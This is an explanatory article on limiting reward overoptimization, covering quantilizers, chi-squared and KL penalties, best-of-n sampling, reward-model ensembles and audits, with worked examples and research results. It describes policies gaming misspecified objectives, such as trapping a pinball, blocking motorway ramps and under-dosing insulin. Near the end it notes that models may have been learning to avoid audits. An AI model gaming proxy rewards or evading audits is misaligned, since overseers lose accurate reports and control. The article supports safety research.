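In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed replacing the greedy rule with a quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution, which gives each action a probability, such as the chance that a person would take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by estimated value, keeps the highest-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of the base probability, and picks one at random in proportion to their base probabilities. With q = 0.1, it samples from the top 10% of the base distribution. With q = 1, it samples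 from the whole base distribution, and as q approaches zero, it becomes greedy among the actions that have some base probability.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes Taylor's main result, which is that the expected cost of relying on a quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected cost of relying on the base. For the proof, let D(a) be the probability that the base takes action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does. The actions it keeps have a total probability of q under the base, so scaling them up to a total of 1 multiplies each by 1/q. Every other action drops to zero, and an action that straddles the cut-off gets less than its full share. So Q(a) is at most D(a)/q for every action. If c(a) is the harm that a causes, and is never negative, then

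Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the expected harm of the base. If the base causes a disaster once in a million decisions and q = 0.01, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 10,000 decisions. The proof doesn't use the value estimates, so the limit holds however wrong they are.

The table applies this to the drone's three routes, with the training flights as the base.

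| q | Chance of flying C | Average estimate | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 8.98 | 9.14 |
| 0.6 | 0.17% | 9.50 | 9.90 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 9.53 | 9.40 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 9.75 | 4.00 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 12.00 | −50.00 |

This is the worst case for a quantilizer because the most harmful route, C, also has the highest estimate. The quantilizer therefore multiplies the chance of flying C by the full 1/q, up to a maximum of 100%.

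Best-of-n has a similar limit. It can only return one of its n draws, so it makes no output more than n times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Under the same limit, a quantilizer's picks rank higher on average. The average pick from the top 1% ranks at the 99.5th percentile of the base distribution, while the average best-of-100 pick ranks at the 99.0th. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that no other rule does better under this limit. A rule that gave some action a probability above D(a)/q would break the limit if all the harm lay in that action, so the best rule gives the top-ranked actions exactly that probability.

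### What the limit on harm leaves out

A quantilizer's base distribution must already be safe. If the base is human decisions and one in a hundred causes a disaster, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could cause a disaster every time, because it can make an outcome up to 1/q = 100 times as likely.

A quantilizer can be unsafe even when the base's average harm is small, because large benefits may be offsetting large harms in that average. Suppose half of the base's actions have an unforeseen benefit of 1,000 and half an unforeseen harm of 1,000. The average harm is zero, but the quantilizer might keep only the harmful half. MIRI lists this as a weakness, and Carey works out when it matters. If the effects missing from the objective can only make things worse than estimated, quantilizing gives the best guarantee. If they can be arbitrarily good but their harm is limited, either copying the base or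 optimizing fully gives a better guarantee. If they have no limit in either direction, copying the base is the only strategy with any guarantee.

Repeated decisions can also multiply the risk. The drone described earlier passes ten junctions and turned left or right at random in training. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 at each junction always takes the turn with the higher estimate, so it always ends up at a place that only one in 1,024 training flights reached. The total harm is still at most twice the average for training flights if harm simply adds up from one turn to the next, but it can be 1,024 times that average if harm depends on the whole route. The developer can avoid this by applying the quantilizer to complete routes, but there may be far too many of them to compare.

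A quantilizer limits how much more often than people it can choose any action, which rules out large gains as well as large harms. With q = 0.01, a brilliant plan that people would think of once in a billion tries gets chosen at most once in ten million. The forum post *when to use quantilization* concludes that the method suits tasks where doing somewhat better than people is enough and where people have shown everything that matters, either in the stated objective or by example. Even then, quantilizing is better than copying people only if the estimate rises enough among fairly common actions to make up for the extra risk.

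One objection to systems that settle for "good enough" results is that they might build a maximizer to do the job, since its results would be good enough. MIRI answers that a quantilizer would rarely do this if actions that hand decisions to maximizers are rare in its base distribution.

Carey tested the idea on three simulated tasks with deliberately poor objectives, using recordings of people as the base. In Mountain Car, the objective rewarded a car for being far to the right, so a fully optimized car stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish. In Hopper, the objective rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward, and the robot fell over. In Video Pinball, the objective was the game score, which a program could raise by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

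Quantilizers did better than full optimization on all three tasks, but only the Hopper quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than plain imitation. On the other two tasks, including Video Pinball, the task where the theory offers a guarantee, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey points out that a real quantilizer has only a sample of the base's behaviour and imitates the best of it imperfectly. The Video Pinball data contained just 380 recorded games, so the top 10% was 38 games.

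### Penalties for distance

Developers more often subtract a penalty for moving away from a base policy, such as the KL penalty in RLHF. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) recommends replacing KL divergence with chi-squared divergence and comparing the situations the two policies reach, not only the actions they pick there.

Chi-squared divergence averages the same ratio of new to old probabilities as KL divergence, but it skips the logarithm and subtracts 1 from the average. Always flying route A has a KL divergence of 0.51 and a chi-squared divergence of 0.67, while always flying C has 6.9 and 999. Chi-squared divergence therefore penalizes rare actions far more heavily.

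With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy is the exponential tilt from earlier, with a factor of e^(V/β) for an action with estimate V. If the penalty is instead β/2 times the chi-squared divergence, the factor is (V − λ)/β, or zero if that is negative, where λ is chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1.

| β | Share of flights on C, KL penalty | Share of flights on C, chi-squared penalty |
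|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 19% | 0.7% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 1.2% |

The same β may not be equally strict in both columns, so the important comparison is how quickly the drone shifts to C as β falls. Even a chi-squared penalty would let the drone fly C most of the time if the penalty were very weak.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee for the chi-squared version. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, which must be positive, and measure each gain over the base in standard deviations of that reward under the base. Then

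true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

The result follows from splitting the proxy into r times the true reward and an uncorrelated remainder with variance 1 − r². Moving a chi-squared distance of χ² from the base can raise the remainder's average by at most √((1 − r²)χ²), so the rest of the proxy gain must come from the true reward.

With r = 0.9 and a proxy gain of 2, the true gain is at least 0.77 if χ² is 9. If χ² is 25, the formula doesn't guarantee any gain. For the three routes, r is only 0.33, but the formula still guarantees that always flying A is worth at least 0.2 more than the training mixture, and the actual difference is 0.86. For always flying C, the formula allows a loss of up to 163, and the actual loss is 59.

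The formula's weak point is r. A developer who tested a few hundred flights would probably see only routes A and B, which the estimates rank correctly. With only two routes in the right order, the correlation is exactly 1, so the formula gives a penalty of zero.

Small changes in a policy's actions can add up in tasks with many steps, so it matters to compare the situations that the policy reaches. In one task that Laidlaw and colleagues studied, giving insulin to simulated diabetes patients, the proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy in its actions, but it pushed patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. The researchers prove that almost none of the penalties that compare only actions can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

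Their other tasks were controlling a few cars in traffic, setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, training a chatbot, and watering tomatoes with a robot in a small grid. In the traffic task, the proxy was average speed. Without a penalty, the controlled cars blocked the ramps onto the motorway, so the traffic already on it sped up while everyone else waited. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

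| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

In the chatbot task, the two kinds of comparison are the same because each prompt gets a single answer. They would differ for a chatbot that holds long conversations or uses tools.

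Any penalty was much better than none, and the chi-squared penalty had its clearest advantage in the insulin and tomato tasks. But the researchers chose the best strength for each penalty by looking at true reward, which a developer would not have. The chi-squared penalty also takes more computation, because nobody can calculate directly how often a policy reaches each situation. The researchers instead trained an extra network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, and that network's output is another learned estimate.

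### Choosing n

In best-of-n sampling, n has two jobs. Raising it makes a good answer more likely to be among the samples, but it also gives the reward model more chances to pick a bad answer that it overrates. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how to balance the two. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and a logarithm, their limit on the loss is

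C/n + ε√n.

Here ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the original model's answers. C measures how well the original model covers good answers, and equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence of some better policy from the original model. The second term grows with √n because best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely as it was under the original model, and so raises the average squared error by at most a factor of n.

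With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the limit on the loss is about 1 at n = 10 and falls to 0.19 at around 160 samples. It rises to 0.33 by 1,000 samples and to about 1 by 10,000, where it is useless because no loss can exceed 1. Making the reward model ten times as accurate reduces the lowest limit by a factor of only about 4.6. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n cannot do better than this in the worst case, even with the ideal n.

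Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two jobs. It draws n answers and uses their scores to estimate λ in the chi-squared formula. It then goes through the answers one by one, accepts each with a probability proportional to (V − λ)/β, and returns the first one it accepts. However many samples the system draws, no answer becomes more than about 1/β times as likely as before, much as a quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely.

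With the right β, the loss is at most about ε√C, or 0.03 in the example, again leaving out constants. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Once n is large enough for a given β, drawing more samples no longer weakens the guarantee. A KL penalty would be much harder to apply in this way, because with β = 0.1 it could take about e¹⁰, or 22,000, samples instead of around ten. The developer still has to choose β, and the ideal value depends on C and ε, which are usually unknown.

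The difference in the experiments was smaller than the theory allows. The table shows how much each of the two methods changed accuracy on school maths problems, compared with a single answer. The experiments used Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, and up to 8,192 samples per problem.

| Reward model | Best-of-n | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
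| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The pessimistic method clearly helped with the weakest reward model and made little difference with the two strongest. The researchers tuned β for each case but kept n at 8,192, which favours their method.

They suggest that these tasks happened to suit best-of-n. When every answer is either right or wrong, the ideal policy spreads its choices over all the right answers in their original proportions, so it doesn't boost any right answer much more than the others. In that case, their theory predicts that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is nearly optimal.

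### Several reward models

If one reward model overrates an answer by chance, another may not. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated Gao's gold-model experiment with groups of five reward models. All five were trained on the same comparisons, but each started from different random settings and received the data in a different order. The researchers combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

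The gold model had 7 billion parameters, and most of the proxies had 44 million. The researchers also ran a version where they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

In best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, the gold score never fell with the lowest score or the disagreement penalty, but it did fall with the average when the labels were noisy. Averaging is less safe because one very high score can outweigh four sensible ones. The final gold score was up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy.

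Reinforcement learning still caused some overoptimization with all three methods. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 to either cautious method stopped the overoptimization with almost no loss of performance. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, and performance dropped noticeably.

Five reward models need more memory and computing power than one, as *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out. Coste and colleagues consider the increase modest because they trained five copies of an existing language model instead of building a larger one from scratch.

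The more serious limit is that the models can make the same mistake. If each of five models independently overrates a bad answer 10% of the time, all five do so only once in 100,000 cases. If the mistake comes from a gap in their shared data, all five may make it together 10% of the time. Five networks that learned about route C from the same lucky flight would all estimate its value at about 12, so their lowest estimate would also be about 12 and a penalty for disagreement would be close to zero.

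*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found this problem in practice. Ensembles did better than single reward models, and better still when their members came from separately pretrained language models, not just separate final training runs. But several kinds of bad output persisted even with those ensembles, because every member made similar errors.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) makes the same point mathematically. Adding unbiased reward models to an ensemble brings the resulting policy closer to the one that the true reward would produce. If the models share a bias, adding more of them makes the system more consistent, but the policy approaches the one that is best according to the biased average instead of the true reward.

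### Feedback on the policy's own outputs

A developer can address shared errors by optimizing the policy for a while, collecting true judgments of its new outputs, retraining the estimate on those judgments, and optimizing again. Optimization makes overrated outputs more common, so the new data contain many examples of the errors the policy is exploiting.

The greedy drone always flies C, so its next 100 flights produce 100 results for C. If each result is either 12 or −112, as before, their average will probably be within about 12 of the true value of −50. If the drone instead flew another 100 flights in the old proportions, there would be a 90% chance that none of them would be on C.

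However, about half of the flights on C would crash. Collecting fresh feedback is safe only if people can judge an action before anyone carries it out, as they can with a chatbot's answer.

Correcting one error may also just lead the policy to choose the next overrated option. Wolf and colleagues (2025) found that repeating RLHF reduces overoptimization from round to round, with diminishing gains, as Wang and colleagues report. Gao's estimate that k rounds add βd log k to the final gold score also implies diminishing gains, since the second round adds 0.69βd and the tenth only about 0.11βd.

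Developers can also add true judgments during training. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues audited a random share of the language model's outputs. They replaced each audited output's proxy score with its gold score, and subtracted a penalty if the proxy had overrated the output by more than a set amount. They varied how often they audited but kept the expected penalty the same, so rarer audits carried larger penalties.

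Frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones. A separate judge preferred the model's answers about 4 percentage points more often when 20% of outputs were audited instead of 2%, while rare severe audits were barely better than none. One likely reason is that frequent audits also replace more of the proxy scores with gold ones. However, they need ten times as many gold scores, which would be expensive if people had to provide them.

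Auditing the most suspicious outputs was no more effective per audit than auditing outputs at random. With this targeted auditing, slightly more outputs than expected fell just below the audit threshold, which may be an early sign that the models were learning to avoid audits.

### Matching the method to the error

Random noise gives little reason to act less greedily when it affects every option equally. With 1,000 options and normally distributed errors that are independent of true value, a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% gets only about 54% of the true gain of a greedy choice. When some options are noisier than others, Bayesian shrinkage can improve the choice. Double estimators and ensembles work best on random noise, because independent mistakes rarely coincide.

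When the data cover some options thinly, a developer should be cautious about those options. A developer limited to fixed data can apply pessimism or a chi-squared penalty and, as Aouad and colleagues suggest, let the KL budget grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A developer who can safely collect new data can do better, because feedback on the policy's own outputs fills the gaps that matter most. Ensembles help only if their members disagree where data are missing.

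A KL penalty protects poorly against heavy-tailed errors, and Kwa and colleagues note that applying it to the situations a policy reaches doesn't solve the problem. In the earlier example, a policy produced answers with rewards above a million once in 100,000 times, yet its KL divergence from the original model was only 0.0003 nats. Its chi-squared divergence is about 100 million, so even a light chi-squared penalty would discourage it. The original model produces such an answer once in 10¹⁸ times, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can make it at most 100 times as likely, or once in 10¹⁶. Both the chi-squared penalty and the quantilizer also suppress real successes that are just as rare.

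An objective that leaves something out is the hardest case, because the estimates can be accurate measures of the wrong thing. MIRI gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market and gives no weight to whether it causes a crash. Ten reward models trained on profits would all give similar estimates, and more data on profits would not help. Staying close to human behaviour can help even when the objective ignores crashes, because traders seldom cause them. But it protects only against harms that the people in the data already took care to avoid. New feedback can add what is missing if the people giving it notice the harm.
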